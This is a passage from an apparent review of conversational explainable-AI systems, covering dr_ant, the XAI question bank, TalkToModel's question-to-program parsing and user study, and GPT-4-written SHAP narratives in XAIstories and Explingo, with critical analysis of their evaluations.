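Kuźba and Biecek found one contrastive question in 621 conversations, but they reserved that category for questions about why two passengers got different predictions. The low count may therefore not be evidence against the theory that people explain by contrast. Van Bouwel and Weber, whose classification Miller reproduces, also include contrasts between what happened to a single object and what might have happened to it instead. A user who asked dr_ant why a passenger would probably die may have meant "rather than survive", and all 73 dialogues in the "why" row could contain contrasts of this kind.

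Users also made comparisons without asking a why-question. They followed up with "what about other passengers" or "what about Jack". Some changed the passenger's details, asked for another prediction and compared the two results themselves. The questions also included comparisons, such as which ticket class did best or whether men were more likely to die than women.

Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, got nearly the opposite count. They collected 168 questions from 15 people about software-generated plans in three scenarios. Of these, 157 were why-questions, and the researchers classed 151 of the 168, or 90%, as contrastive. But 75 of them asked why the plan included an action rather than leaving it out. A simple "Why is it doing that?" would presumably fall into this group, because the foil is just the absence of the action.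 Only 35 questions set one action against another. If Kuźba and Biecek had used the same rule, they would have counted most of their "why" questions as contrastive.

The difference between 1 in 621 and 90% therefore seems to come largely from the sorting rules. The situations also differed. The people who questioned the plans knew the planning problem well and could expect a particular plan, but someone who has just invented a Titanic passenger may not expect any particular result.

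The theory still holds if a bare "why" is read as "Why P rather than not-P?", but a foil that vague loses the practical benefit of contrast, which is a shorter answer. Miller describes an argument by the philosopher Peter Lipton that answering this question amounts to giving all the causes of P.

### A bank of questions from product designers

In *Questioning the AI*, the IBM researchers Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020) started from existing explanation methods rather than from conversations. They listed what the methods can compute and wrote down the questions each could answer. For example, a feature attribution answers "Why?", and a counterfactual search answers "How could this case get a different prediction?" (This is Sarah Miller, not Tim Miller, who wrote the review of explanation research.)

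The XAI question bank has nine categories. Three cover the model's training data, its output and its performance. One covers how the model works overall. The other five concern individual cases: why, why not, what if, what would have to change to get a different prediction, and what could change without altering the current one.

Liao and her colleagues then interviewed 20 people who designed AI products at IBM and asked what their users wanted to know. The interviews produced 170 user questions, of which 124 fitted the nine categories. The researchers set aside 22 others that made sense only for a particular product, such as "what is the summary of the article?", and drew five new forms of question from the remaining 24. These included how a system would change over time and what its terms meant.

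The designers often ranked "why" and "why not" questions at the top, and users of every product asked them, typically after a surprising result. One designer, who worked on a supply-chain tool, explained that the reason for a predicted late delivery matters to users because they can do nothing about the weather but might fix a small problem with a phone call. Another worked on a sales tool that used LIME to explain its predictions. The explanation might be that trousers would not sell because they were boot cut, but the designer wanted to know whether a skinny cut would have made a difference. Users can't ask this kind of what-if follow-up to a why-question when all they have is a fixed list of feature scores.

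The designers reported only three questions about hypothetical changes, while what-if questions were nearly the most common kind put to dr_ant. The two counts measure different things, but differences between the products probably explain part of the gap. Commercial software rarely offered what-if explanations, whereas dr_ant let people change a passenger's details and answered what-if questions from the start. Liao and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that people want different explanations once they learn what kinds are possible. Low demand in a survey is therefore a weak reason to leave a kind of question out of a chatbot.

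The evidence is second-hand, because the designers were recalling what their users had asked, and the designers all worked for the same company. Researchers have nonetheless used the question bank widely. *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences* (2021) turned it into a guide for matching users' questions to explanation methods, and *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-based XAI Systems* (2024) used it as the main framework for choosing what participants could ask. The bank is less suited to finding needs that no explanation method meets, because its original categories came from questions that software could already answer, although the interviews broadened it.

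### What doctors and policy researchers wanted

Dr_ant's users were mostly trying out a toy problem, but for *Rethinking Explainability as a Dialogue*, Lakkaraju, Slack and colleagues (2022) interviewed 26 people who used explanation methods at work. Fourteen were doctors who also did research and used models that diagnose diseases, and twelve were policy researchers who studied models for financial decisions such as loan approvals. All had used post-hoc methods such as LIME and SHAP, but only 11 said they understood LIME's technical details, and none understood those of any other method.

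All 26 participants liked getting some insight into a model they could not interpret. Their main complaint was that they could not question it further. 24 disliked being unable to follow up on an explanation, and 23 disliked being unable to ask their own questions. Apparently 24 suggested a dialogue unprompted, and one of the other two wanted it when asked. Several imagined treating the model as a colleague they could ask to justify a diagnosis.

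For such a dialogue, 24 of them wanted to stop writing commands to produce explanations, 23 wanted the system to remember the context, and 21 wanted replies in real time. Seventeen wanted the system to choose the explanation method. Few were equipped to make that choice themselves, but leaving it to the system would also hide it from them, and different methods can give conflicting explanations.

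Twenty-four also wanted the system to report how accurate its explanations were (explainer fidelity), which conversation alone does not provide. One interviewee said, "I constantly struggle with worrying about using an incorrect explanation." Lakkaraju and colleagues note that LIME and SHAP can give different results when run twice on the same case, and that few measures of explanation quality exist.

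The interviews are good evidence of what frustrated these 26 people, but weaker evidence that dialogue would help them. They were describing a system they had not used, to researchers who proposed one in the same paper. Sokol and Flach's small LIMETREE experiment also suggested that people can like an explanation tool without using it well.

### Where fixed intents run out

The interviewees wanted to ask their own questions, and a fixed list of intents handles those badly. Kuźba and Biecek suggest that their approach could transfer to other models and datasets, but much of dr_ant was specific to the Titanic. Its lists of details included ticket classes and ports, and it had intents for stating an age or a fare. To adapt it to loans, a developer would have to replace these, write new training sentences about savings and employment, and correct the mistakes that real users exposed. A new explanation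 method would also need an intent, example sentences and code to produce the reply.

Differences in wording make the task harder. Lakkaraju and colleagues point out that asking for "the most important features" means the same thing as asking what inputs the model relied on. Doctors and bankers also use different terms, so sentences collected in one field may be of little use in another.

Combined questions multiply the number of intents a chatbot needs. Suppose it has five, for predictions, reasons, what-ifs, important features and ways to improve. If people can ask each question about one passenger, about a group, or about the difference between two groups, the developer needs 15 intents. Letting people change a detail first, as in "If the women over 60 had travelled first class, which features would have mattered most?", doubles that to 30. At dr_ant's rate of about 22 training sentences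 per intent, the developer would need about 660 sentences to cover five basic questions.

Extracting details from a message saves some of this work, because one intent can serve every age and ticket class. It helps less when a message requires several steps in order, such as selecting the women over 60, changing their ticket class and then ranking the features. An intent is a single label, so it does not record their order.

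Developers may need to support combined questions even though Dr_ant's users rarely changed two features in one question. Of the 26 doctors and policy researchers, 24 considered better explanations for subgroups important, and answering a question about a subgroup involves both selecting the group and carrying out the request. A parse can represent these as separate steps in a short program. *TalkToModel* (2022) introduced a grammar for this purpose that covers 30 of the question bank's 31 core questions, excluding the socio-technical ones.

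## TalkToModel and the translation of questions into programs, 2022 to 2023

Three of the researchers who had interviewed doctors and policy researchers later built the kind of dialogue their interviewees wanted. In *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel*, Slack, Krishna and colleagues (2022) replaced the fixed list of intents with a small programming language. A language model translates each typed question into a short program, called a parse. Ordinary software runs the program, and sentence templates turn the result into an answer.

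TalkToModel works with models that classify the rows of a table, where each row might describe a loan applicant or a patient. Slack and colleagues set it up for three datasets: medical records for predicting diabetes, the German credit data that Glass-Box also used, and COMPAS, a set of criminal records for predicting whether a defendant will reoffend.

### A grammar and thousands of generated questions

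The language has 24 commands, which Slack and colleagues call operations. "Filter" selects rows, "change" raises, lowers or sets a feature, and "predict" runs the model. Others list the most important features, search for counterfactual explanations, look for patterns in the model's mistakes or define a technical term. A grammar specifies how the operations combine and which arguments each one accepts.

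When somebody loads a new table, the software adds its feature names and categories to the grammar, so if the table holds only age and income, a parse can't refer to any other feature. Nobody can list every possible number, so the software takes numbers from the question, including ones written as words, such as "fifty-five". Slack and colleagues also made the query language resemble English so that language models would translate questions into it more accurately. For example, "What are the three most important features for people older than thirty-five?" becomes "filter age greater than 35 and topk 3".

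To learn the translation, a language model needs many examples of questions with their parses. Slack and colleagues wrote 687 templates, each a question with blanks and a parse with the same blanks. One is a request to explain the predictions on data where some feature is greater than some number. The software fills the blanks with names and values from the table, typically producing between 20,000 and 40,000 pairs. A bank that adopted TalkToModel could reuse the templates with its own table, instead of writing new training sentences as it would for a chatbot like dr_ant. But most of the variety in the generated pairs comes from names and numbers, because the phrasing is limited to 687 templates written by a few researchers.

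Slack and colleagues then fine-tuned (further trained) T5, a fairly small language model that converts one text into another, on these pairs. T5 writes a parse one fragment at a time, and on its own it might write something the software could not run. To prevent this, the software uses guided decoding, which gives a probability of zero to every fragment that the grammar does not allow next. After "filter age greater than", for example, only a number from the question can follow.

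Guided decoding ensures that every parse runs, but a parse can still be wrong. For example, a question about savings could become a grammatical program about income.

### One question, step by step

In a sample conversation about diabetes, the user asks what the model predicts for patients older than 30, and what would happen to those predictions if their body mass index (BMI) rose by 10. Slack and colleagues print the answer without the parse, but in their grammar the second half would look roughly like this:

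`filter age greater than 30 and change bmi increase 10 and predict`

The filter keeps the patients over 30. The change adds 10 to each patient's BMI and leaves the other seven features the same. The model predicts diabetes for 53.2% of the group before the change and 69.9% after it.

The order of the commands makes no difference here, but it would if the user asked what would happen if patients over 30 were five years younger. Filtering first would keep everyone over 30, while changing the ages first would keep only those actually over 35.

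The answer describes the model and is not a medical forecast. Gaining that much weight would probably change a person's glucose too, but the program holds glucose fixed. It also adds 10 to the BMI of patients who are already very heavy, which may produce patients unlike any in the training data. The rise of 16.7 percentage points is a net figure, so it doesn't show which patients' predictions changed.

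The user then asks how important BMI is for the over-thirty group. TalkToModel replies that BMI is "highly important", with an average rank of 2.86 out of eight features. When the user asks which two features matter more "for these people", it lists the top two, glucose and a score for family history of diabetes. This list answers the question only because BMI happens to rank about third.

T5 receives one question at a time, so it cannot work out whom "these people" refers to. It can output the operation "previous filter", and the software then looks up the last filter in the conversation. If that was also a "previous filter", the software keeps going back until it finds the original condition. A second operation retrieves the user's last request, so that "what about people under 20?" can repeat it for a new group. Slack and colleagues preferred these explicit operations to a neural network's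 memory of the conversation because they are easier to rely on.

### Why the answers come from templates

Each operation has a template for its result, and the software joins the templates when a question needs several operations. Slack and colleagues chose templates over generated text so that the answers would contain nothing invented. A phrase such as "highly important" is a partial exception, because somebody has to decide which ranks it applies to.

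The templates also repeat the conditions behind an answer, such as "on data with age greater than 30". In TalkToModel this repetition is often the only way to notice a wrong parse, though some visitors found similar repetition tedious in Glass-Box. *SimXAI* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asked, "What if the glucose was 50?" and then, "What if it was 105?" TalkToModel kept glucose at 50, set BMI to 105 and predicted diabetes. With glucose at 105, the prediction would have been no diabetes. The reply accurately reported the program's result and named both values, so a careful reader could have caught the error, but someone who only wanted to know whether the prediction had changed might well have missed it.

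### Choosing between LIME and SHAP

A user who asks "Why?" rarely names an explanation method, so TalkToModel picks one of five. One is KernelSHAP, which estimates SHAP values by sampling. The other four are versions of LIME that fit their linear formulas over neighborhoods of different sizes around the case. All five produce a feature attribution, but they define importance differently and may rank the features differently.

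The selection rests on a simple idea. If a feature really matters to a prediction, disturbing it should move the prediction a lot. For each candidate, the software adds a little random noise to the feature that the candidate ranks first and measures how far the prediction moves on average. It repeats this with the top two features, the top three, and so on up to half of all the features, and adds up the averages. The candidate with the highest total wins. In symbols, the score is

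$$\text{Faith}(\phi)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left|f(x)-f(x+\varepsilon_n\odot m_k)\right|$$

where *x* is the person's data, *f(x)* is the predicted probability and $\phi$ is the feature attribution under test. The mask $m_k$ has a 1 for each of the *k* features with the largest contributions, ignoring plus and minus signs, and a 0 for the rest. Multiplying the noise $\varepsilon_n$ by the mask confines it to those *k* features. Slack and colleagues use 10,000 random draws (*N*) and noise with a spread of 0.05. With the eight features of the diabetes data, *K* is 4.

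Suppose a loan model has four features, so *K* is 2. LIME ranks income first and savings second, while SHAP ranks age first and income second. Adding noise to income alone changes the predicted risk by 0.04 on average, and adding noise to both income and savings changes it by 0.05, so LIME scores 0.09. Adding noise to age alone changes the risk by 0.01, and adding noise to both age and income changes it by 0.04, so SHAP scores 0.05. TalkToModel would therefore explain this prediction with LIME, which has the higher score.

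Noise makes no sense for a category such as type of job, so the software draws a random value from the same column 30% of the time. When two candidates score within 0.01 of each other, it chooses the one whose ranking changes less under small changes to the input.

With five candidates, four sets of features and 10,000 draws, one patient could require 200,000 predictions. According to the project's code page, *TalkToModel*, the software therefore does many computations, mostly of explanations, before the chat starts.

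### What the fidelity score misses

The score tests explainer fidelity, and few conversational systems before TalkToModel had such a test. But it checks only part of what an attribution tells the user. In *Accurate Estimation of Feature Importance Faithfulness for Tree Models*, Gajewski, Karczmarz and colleagues (2024) point out that a closely related measure, the prediction gap, depends only on the order of the features. The same is true of this score, so contributions of 0.25 for income and 0.15 for savings score the same as 0.39 and 0.01. The formula also ignores signs, so an explanation would not score lower for reporting that low savings reduced the risk when they actually raised it. These omissions matter less when the reply gives only ranks, as in the BMI conversation.

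Small noise is also a questionable test for models made of decision trees, including the one in Slack and colleagues' user study. A tree's output changes only when a feature crosses a threshold. If the highest glucose threshold were 150, a little noise would not change the prediction for a patient with a glucose of 180, even if high glucose were the main reason for it. Glucose would look unimportant on this test, and a method that ranked some borderline feature first would score better. SHAP would give weight to glucose because it compares the patient with others whose glucose is lower, which is arguably what somebody asking "Why me?" wants to know.

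Slack and colleagues tested their selection procedure with the prediction gap and found that it beat every candidate explanation on all three datasets. On the diabetes data, perturbing the features it ranked in the top half moved the prediction by 0.107 on average, against 0.083 for SHAP and at most 0.072 for LIME. This is weaker support than it looks, because the procedure picks whichever explanation does best on nearly the same test. Gajewski and colleagues built a feature ranking to maximise a squared version of the gap. It beat SHAP on that measure, which they did not find very surprising, but SHAP did better on a test that removes the top-ranked features and retrains the model.

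Such reversals are not unusual. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, showed that any two of three established tests can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite order. They argue that the setting must justify the choice of test, because that choice partly determines which explanation ranks higher. A developer checking how stable a prediction is might reasonably choose small noise, but a bank explaining a refusal would need some other reason to choose it.

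Disturbed inputs can also mislead by being unrealistic. *AttributionLab* (2023) compared tests of this type with known correct attributions for image models, and the tests became unreliable when the disturbed images were unlike the training data. TalkToModel's noise is small enough to limit this problem for numerical features, but swapping categories at random could still produce unrealistic combinations, such as a nineteen-year-old who is retired.

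Even a good test would only find the best of the five candidates, and all five might describe the model badly. The one selected can also differ from patient to patient, so an average rank such as BMI's 2.86 may combine ranks based on LIME's definition of importance with ranks based on SHAP's.

### How often T5 got the parse right

To test the translation, Slack and colleagues wrote 50 questions with correct parses for each dataset. Workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, rewrote every question eight times in their own words. The researchers then used other ratings to remove rewrites that had changed the meaning, and inspected the rest. This gave 200 questions for German credit, 146 for COMPAS and 190 for diabetes. A parse counted as correct only if it matched the reference exactly.

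The table shows the percentage of correct parses. Questions are "familiar" if the combination of operations they need appears in the training pairs, and "new" otherwise. The last two columns give the overall results of two alternatives. GPT-J, a larger language model, received five or ten examples with each question but no further training. Nearest neighbour reuses the parse of the most similar training question.

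| Dataset | T5 Large, familiar | T5 Large, new | T5 Large, overall | GPT-J, best overall | Nearest neighbour, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 74.6 | 44.6 | 63.5 | 40.0 | 16.5 |
| COMPAS | 76.9 | 24.1 | 66.4 | 42.5 | 21.9 |
| Diabetes | 84.4 | 51.2 | 76.8 | 44.7 | 8.4 |

Training on generated pairs helped. Even the smallest version of T5 beat GPT-J, which has about a hundred times as many parameters. Nearest neighbour got none of the new combinations right, because it can only return a parse it already has.

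TalkToModel was weakest on new combinations, which were the main reason for having a grammar. The grammar can express them, but T5 Large got only 62 of 146 right across the three datasets. More templates might not have helped much. When Slack and colleagues retrained a mid-sized T5 with between 20% and 100% of the templates, accuracy on familiar combinations was still rising at 100%, while accuracy on new ones seemed to level off.

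These results date from 2022, when Slack and colleagues could not test models larger than GPT-J but suspected that larger ones would do better. *CoXQL* (Wang, Anikina and colleagues, 2024) reports 93.8% with Llama 3 70B and an added check on the form of each parse, although requests with several details, such as a number of features and a method, remained difficult. *Explainability Assistant* (Krjutškov, Barbu and colleagues, 2026) reports up to 94% for a successor that uses tool calling. Each group used its own test questions, so the gain over TalkToModel's 76.8% is approximate.

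### Six failures in a thousand

Slack and colleagues report that the system failed to resolve only six of the more than 1,000 messages participants typed during the user study. Most of the six were requests for elaboration, such as "more description". So few failures are hard to reconcile with a parser that got almost a quarter of the diabetes test questions wrong, unless the two figures measure different things.

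Guided decoding turns almost any message into a program that runs, so a misunderstood question usually produces a fluent answer to a different question. The glucose mix-up that Nguyen and colleagues found would count as a wrong parse but could easily pass as a resolved message. Exact matching may also mark a parse as wrong when it gives the same answer as the reference but applies two filters in the opposite order.

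Participants could also try again if an answer looked wrong. The 58 people answered five questions each with TalkToModel, 290 in all, and sent about three and a half messages per question. Some questions may have needed several steps, but some of the messages were presumably second attempts. The study questions were also fairly plain, whereas Slack and colleagues had written some of the test questions to be difficult.

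In a less favourable recent retest, Nguyen and colleagues asked 30 people without special expertise to answer nine questions about the diabetes model. The participants got 53% right with the original TalkToModel, counting "unable to answer" as wrong, and 84% with a replacement that used a tool-calling language model to handle the conversation. Nguyen and colleagues had built the replacement, and they deliberately included questions that depend on earlier ones, where T5 is weak. Still, both systems used the same explanations, so the lower score must come mainly from the way TalkToModel interprets questions and words its answers.

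### Health workers, specialists and a dashboard

Slack and colleagues compared TalkToModel with explainerdashboard, a popular open-source tool in which users click through tabs of charts and tables. They recruited 45 health workers, including doctors, pharmacists, dentists and medical scribes. Of these, 43 had no experience with machine learning or had only read about it online. Another 13 participants had taken at least a graduate-level course in the subject.

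After a tutorial, each participant answered five multiple-choice questions with each tool. The two sets of questions were similar but used different numbers, and the researchers randomised the order of the tools. One question was whether glucose mattered more than age for a certain patient's prediction. Another was how probable diabetes would be for patient 293 if the patient's BMI fell by five. Participants could also choose "Could not determine".

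Slack and colleagues report what share of the questions people completed and what share of those they got right. Multiplying the two gives the share of all questions, including the ones people gave up on, that they answered correctly.

| Group and tool | Completed | Correct among completed | Correct among all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health workers, dashboard | 74.7% | 66.1% | 49% (111 of 225) |
| Health workers, TalkToModel | 86.2% | 91.8% | 79% (178 of 225) |
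| Trained group, dashboard | 73.8% | 62.5% | 46% (30 of 65) |
| Trained group, TalkToModel | 93.9% | 100% | 94% (61 of 65) |

People were also faster with TalkToModel, taking a median of 76.3 seconds per question compared with 158.8 with the dashboard. The differences are large, and the same people used both tools, so the results are hard to attribute to chance or to a weaker group. The trained group did no better with the dashboard than the health workers did, which suggests that much of the difficulty was in finding information in it.

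Slack and colleagues trace nearly half of the wrong answers given with the dashboard to two questions about the most important features for one patient. To answer them, a user had to open the right tab, switch to explanations of single cases, pick the patient and compare the features. These questions account for about 27 of the health workers' 57 wrong answers. If they had got all 27 right, they would have reached 61% with the dashboard, still well short of 79%.

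Those errors may also have occurred because the two tools used different explanation methods, which can disagree about which feature is most important. The dashboard shows SHAP values, according to Krjutškov and colleagues, whereas TalkToModel might have selected LIME for the same patient. A participant could then have read the dashboard correctly and still disagreed with the answer key. Slack and colleagues do not say whether they checked for this.

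The study tested whether people could get facts about a model out of a tool, but not whether they could use those facts to make better decisions. No participant had to diagnose a patient or decide whether to follow a prediction that might be wrong. A nurse who correctly finds that glucose ranks above age may still not know whether to trust the model about her patient. The questions also suited TalkToModel, because most correspond closely to one or two of its operations.

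### The specialist who wanted the data

Most participants preferred TalkToModel. Among the health workers, 82% found it easier than the dashboard, and 73% said they would be more likely to use it in future. A physical therapist said that using the dashboard meant searching for information without knowing where it was. In the trained group, 85% found TalkToModel easier, but only 7 of 13 said they would be more likely to use it, even though the group gave no wrong answers with it.

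One of them wrote, "I would almost always rather look at the data myself" than get an answer within seconds. TalkToModel can list rows of data on request, but it usually replies with only a result, such as "69.9%", without the patient records behind it. Someone trained to look for odd values and coding errors, like the mislabelled column in the German credit data, would want to check those records. Slack and colleagues suggest adding charts of the raw data and of the steps in each analysis.

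As they answered, the trained participants rated their confidence about equally with the two tools, but they got every completed question right with TalkToModel and more than a third wrong with the dashboard. Their confidence was evidently a poor guide to whether they understood the model, as Walton would have predicted. The health workers' trust in TalkToModel rose over their five questions, from roughly "somewhat agree" to "agree". Slack and colleagues warn that a tool this easy to use could give people without technical training a false sense of trust in the underlying model. Their study can't show whether that happened, because no one had to judge whether a particular patient's prediction should be believed.

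## Language models that write up feature scores as stories, from 2023

Slack and colleagues had TalkToModel answer from templates so that a language model could not add anything to the answers. Martens, Hinns and colleagues (2023), in *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models*, gave up that protection to get explanations that read better. Their method, XAIstories, passes the SHAP values behind a prediction to GPT-4, which writes the whole explanation as a short narrative. Users don't type questions, so the software cannot misinterpret them.

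### What GPT-4 receives

Martens and colleagues trained random forests on three tables. One was the German credit data. From the other two, the models predicted whether a pupil would fail mathematics and whether a football team would have the man of the match. For each prediction, TreeSHAP computes the SHAP values and the software assembles a prompt from four parts:

1. A description of the data, with the meaning of each feature and of the outcome that the model predicts.
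2. An account of what SHAP values are, followed by the prediction for this case and whether it turned out to be right.
3. A request for a plausible, fluent story about why the model could have made this prediction. The story should cover only the features with the largest SHAP values, positive or negative, run to eight sentences at most and end with a summary.
4. A table with the value and the SHAP value of every feature.

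The restriction to the largest values addresses a weakness of SHAP, which is that it gives every feature a number. The length limit and the summary are there because research on science communication suggests that both can make a narrative more persuasive. GPT-4's input also includes whether the prediction was right. A bank can't know this when it decides on a loan, so a live system would have to leave it out.

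A story can explain a model's prediction plausibly without giving the actual reason for it. In a story about a pupil predicted to fail, GPT-4 wrote that poor health "could be affecting their ability to focus on academics." The SHAP values contain nothing about concentration, so GPT-4 supplied that link from its general knowledge.

### Stories about misread photographs

Martens and colleagues also made a version for image classifiers, based on counterfactual explanations. Software divides a photograph into labelled parts, such as "cloud" or "person", then blurs one part at a time and reruns the classifier. If the class changes, the blurred part is the counterfactual. GPT-4 then receives the original class, the blurred part, the new class and a written description of the picture. The researchers used only misclassified photographs, because in a correctly classified one the counterfactual is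 the recognised object itself, such as the dog in a photograph classified as "dog".

One classifier mislabeled a photograph of a lighthouse as a missile, but stopped doing so when the software blurred a cloud. GPT-4 wrote that the cloud might resemble the trail of a missile launch. The blurring showed that the cloud affected the classification, but GPT-4's explanation of why is a guess. The classifier might equally have learned that photographs of missiles tend to show a lot of sky.

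In the first of four surveys, 82 people on Mechanical Turk wrote their own explanations of six such errors and compared them with GPT-4's. They found GPT-4's at least as convincing as their own 75.4% of the time, or 66.8% when GPT-4 wrote its stories without the counterfactual. Martens and colleagues tested both figures against 50%, which is easy to exceed because the count includes ties. If the options were "worse", "similar" and "better", random choices would favour GPT-4 or tie two times in three. The researchers also report a tenfold gain in speed, but this compares the 68 seconds that people took to write a story with the 5 seconds they took to read and judge one.

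### A narrative and a list of scores

Cedro and Martens (2026), in *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations*, call a plain restatement of SHAP values in sentences a description rather than a narrative. They show the difference with the example of a 22-year-old renter who asks to borrow 3,632 euros and is predicted to be a good credit risk. The size of the loan pushed the prediction toward bad risk by 0.13, while age pushed it toward good risk by 0.12 and renting did so by 0.04.

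The description lists the features in order, giving each one's value and SHAP contribution in the same sentence pattern. In the narrative, the loan amount pushes toward bad risk, and then the applicant's age "acts as the strongest counterweight". This makes it easier to see which factors pushed the prediction in opposite directions. But the narrative also describes the model as looking at the loan amount first, and that sequence comes from the storytelling, not from how a random forest works.

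Cedro and Martens give four rules for a narrative. It should have a beginning, middle and end joined by connecting words, identify causes and effects, avoid list-like repetition, and use a varied vocabulary with active verbs. They also propose seven automatic measures. One is based on perplexity, which is higher the worse a language model predicts a text. Software shuffles the sentences and calculates

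$$\text{continuous structure rate}=\frac{\text{PPL}_{\text{shuffled}}-\text{PPL}_{\text{ordered}}}{\text{PPL}_{\text{ordered}}}$$

Shuffling should raise the perplexity of a story more than that of a list. In the loan example, it raised the perplexity of the narrative from 15.10 to 22.89, or 52%, and that of the description from 4.65 to 6.49, or 40%. But template text scored slightly higher than XAIstories on the COMPAS and stroke data, so the measure doesn't always separate the two. Across all seven measures, none of which involved readers, XAIstories was still the most narrative method, and TalkToModel's templates were classed as descriptions.

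None of these measures checks whether a story is true. Cedro and Martens print the output of several systems for nearly the same loan case, this time written by the newer GPT-4.1. In the XAIstories version, the large loan "may signal confidence in repayment ability", and the applicant's youth is a possible concern that other factors outweighed. In fact, the loan amount counted against the applicant, and youth was the strongest point in their favour.

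TalkToModel's template also does badly on this case. Its output describes the applicant as a good credit risk, then adds that the loan amount "has a positive influence on the prediction". Here "positive" means toward bad risk, but most people would think a larger loan helped. A developer can fix the template for all applicants with one correction, whereas a language model may make a different mistake in each story.

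The cause-and-effect rule risks presenting an attribution as a cause. Musicco, Danese and colleagues (2026) warn in *Who Are You Explaining To?* that fluent explanations can do this and can also weaken the connection to the evidence. For example, a large SHAP value for savings is not evidence that savings make people repay their loans.

### The applicant who rents

Martens and colleagues print one loan story beside a table of the applicant's details. The applicant is 27, unemployed and overdrawn, has savings of less than 100 Deutschmarks, and wants to borrow 750 for education. The model recommends refusal. GPT-4 names the overdrawn account as the largest factor against the applicant and adds that unemployment also weighed heavily. It also writes, "They reside in their own house", but the table lists the applicant's housing as "rent".

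The mistake probably comes from another row, which gives the applicant's property as "real estate". A person can own real estate and still rent their home, but GPT-4 seems to have merged the two facts. It also wrongly wrote that the applicant "recently took a loan" of 750 marks, when this is the loan the model would refuse. It described savings of less than 100 marks as "a significant savings amount". The story ends with a remark about the model's general emphasis on financial stability, which nobody could infer from one applicant.

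An applicant who read this would notice the house and might think the bank had mixed up two files. The bank would then check its records and find nothing wrong. A loan officer who read only the story would have no reason to check. Martens and colleagues took GPT-4's first response instead of picking the best of several, so errors like these were probably not rare at the time.

### Who found the stories convincing

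In the second survey, 66 lay people on Mechanical Turk each judged two SHAP stories. They saw an overview of the features but no SHAP values, so they could not check whether GPT-4 had identified the important features correctly. In the third survey, 36 data scientists from the researchers' own network answered the same questions. They saw the SHAP values and a plot, and rated the stories both for their own use and for a general audience. The table shows the percentage of favourable answers.

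| Judgment | Lay people | Data scientists, own use | Data scientists, for a general audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing interpretation | 93.2 | 77.8 | – |
| Easy to interpret | 92.4 | 61.1 | 91.7 |
| More confident of understanding the prediction | 79.7 | 38.9 | 91.7 |
| Faster to understand | 87.5 | 44.4 | 88.9 |
| Would like to use them | 92.2 | 61.1 | 83.3 |

The 93.2% shows that GPT-4 could write a believable account, as the prompt asked, but not that the account was correct. Only 38.9% of the data scientists felt more confident in their own understanding with the stories, though nearly all expected the stories to make a general audience more confident. They may have been right that lay people need more help with a SHAP plot, but they were recommending the stories for readers less able to catch a mistake.

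Five data scientists objected that the stories made assumptions, and one described a narrative as "postulating beyond the facts". Six others saw little value in repeating what the plot already showed. Another pointed out that checking a story against the numbers is easier than writing one. This suggests a more modest use for the method, in which a language model drafts the explanation and someone with the SHAP values corrects it before the applicant sees it.

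### Testing comprehension

The fourth survey is more informative because its questions had right and wrong answers. Sixty-eight people took the role of a bank employee and answered four types of question about credit decisions, once with a SHAP story and once with a SHAP plot.

| Question | Correct with stories | Correct with plots | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Which one-sentence summary best explains the assessment? | 83.8% | 33.8% | below 0.001 |
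| 2. How would changing two features probably affect the decision? | 64.7% | 48.5% | 0.029 |
| 3. Which statement matches the story or plot? | 67.6% | 61.7% | 0.237 |
| 4. Which credit decision would you make? | 44.1% | 44.1% | 0.500 |

Question 1 asks for the best summary, and the prompt tells GPT-4 to end each story with one, which explains the 50-point gap. Participants could match the story's last lines to one of the options, but with a plot they had to summarise it themselves. Saving them that work is useful, but it doesn't show that they understood the model better. A story with a wrong summary would presumably have led them to a wrong answer just as easily.

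Question 2 is better evidence, since people had to apply the explanation, as in Walton's examination dialogue. The difference was 11 people out of 68. Each question also concerned a different applicant, so part of the gap could be because one case was harder than the other. On question 3, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

The stories made no difference to the credit decision. Answers to this question counted as correct if they agreed with the model, so a higher score would not necessarily have meant better lending. Participants took 10.6% longer to answer with the stories, though 72.1% rated the stories as the faster format.

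### Explingo and its examples

XAIstories gives GPT-4 instructions but no sample of the writing it should produce. In *Explingo*, Zytek, Pido and colleagues (2024) asked users to write a few samples for their own field and added an automatic check on the result. One GPT-4o component, the Narrator, writes the text, and another, the Grader, scores it.

The Narrator receives the name, value and SHAP contribution of each top feature, along with a note on what the model predicts. For a house-price model, it might receive a living area of 2,090 square feet with a contribution of 16,382.07 and write that the living space raises the predicted price by about $16,400. Zytek and colleagues call this a narrative, but Explingo's output scored as description when Cedro and Martens tested it. The samples given to the language model were single long sentences, and it copied their form.

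The Grader scores four qualities:

- **Accuracy** is 1 if every value and direction in the text is right, and 0 otherwise.
- **Completeness** is 2 if the text gives every feature with its value and direction, 1 if it leaves out some of these details, and 0 if it omits a feature.
- **Fluency** runs from 0 to 4 and measures how closely the style matches the user's samples.
- **Conciseness** also runs from 0 to 4 and depends only on the word count. A text gets full marks up to a set number of words per feature and nothing at twice that number. With three features and a limit of 15 words each, 45 words score 4, 60 words score 2.67 and 90 words score 0.

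Weights then scale each quality's score to a maximum of 4, for a total of 16. A company could use the Grader as a filter and show the ordinary SHAP chart whenever a text scores too low. On 50 test texts, the Grader matched human accuracy labels 96% of the time, and passed one of the 16 texts that people had marked inaccurate. But Zytek and colleagues had revised the Grader's prompt on the same 50 texts until agreement reached at least 95%, so it may do worse on new ones.

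The researchers generated 2,197 texts from 169 explanations. Some prompts included only hand-written samples, while others also included "bootstrapped" samples, which software generated and kept only if they received perfect or near-perfect grades.

| Samples in the prompt | Accuracy | Completeness | Fluency | Conciseness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.00 | 4.00 | 2.47 | 0.85 | 11.32 |
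| 1 hand-written | 3.29 | 3.51 | 3.62 | 3.75 | 14.17 |
| 5 hand-written | 3.11 | 3.29 | 3.64 | 3.67 | 13.71 |
| 1 hand-written, 3 bootstrapped | 3.80 | 3.80 | 3.70 | 3.73 | 15.03 |
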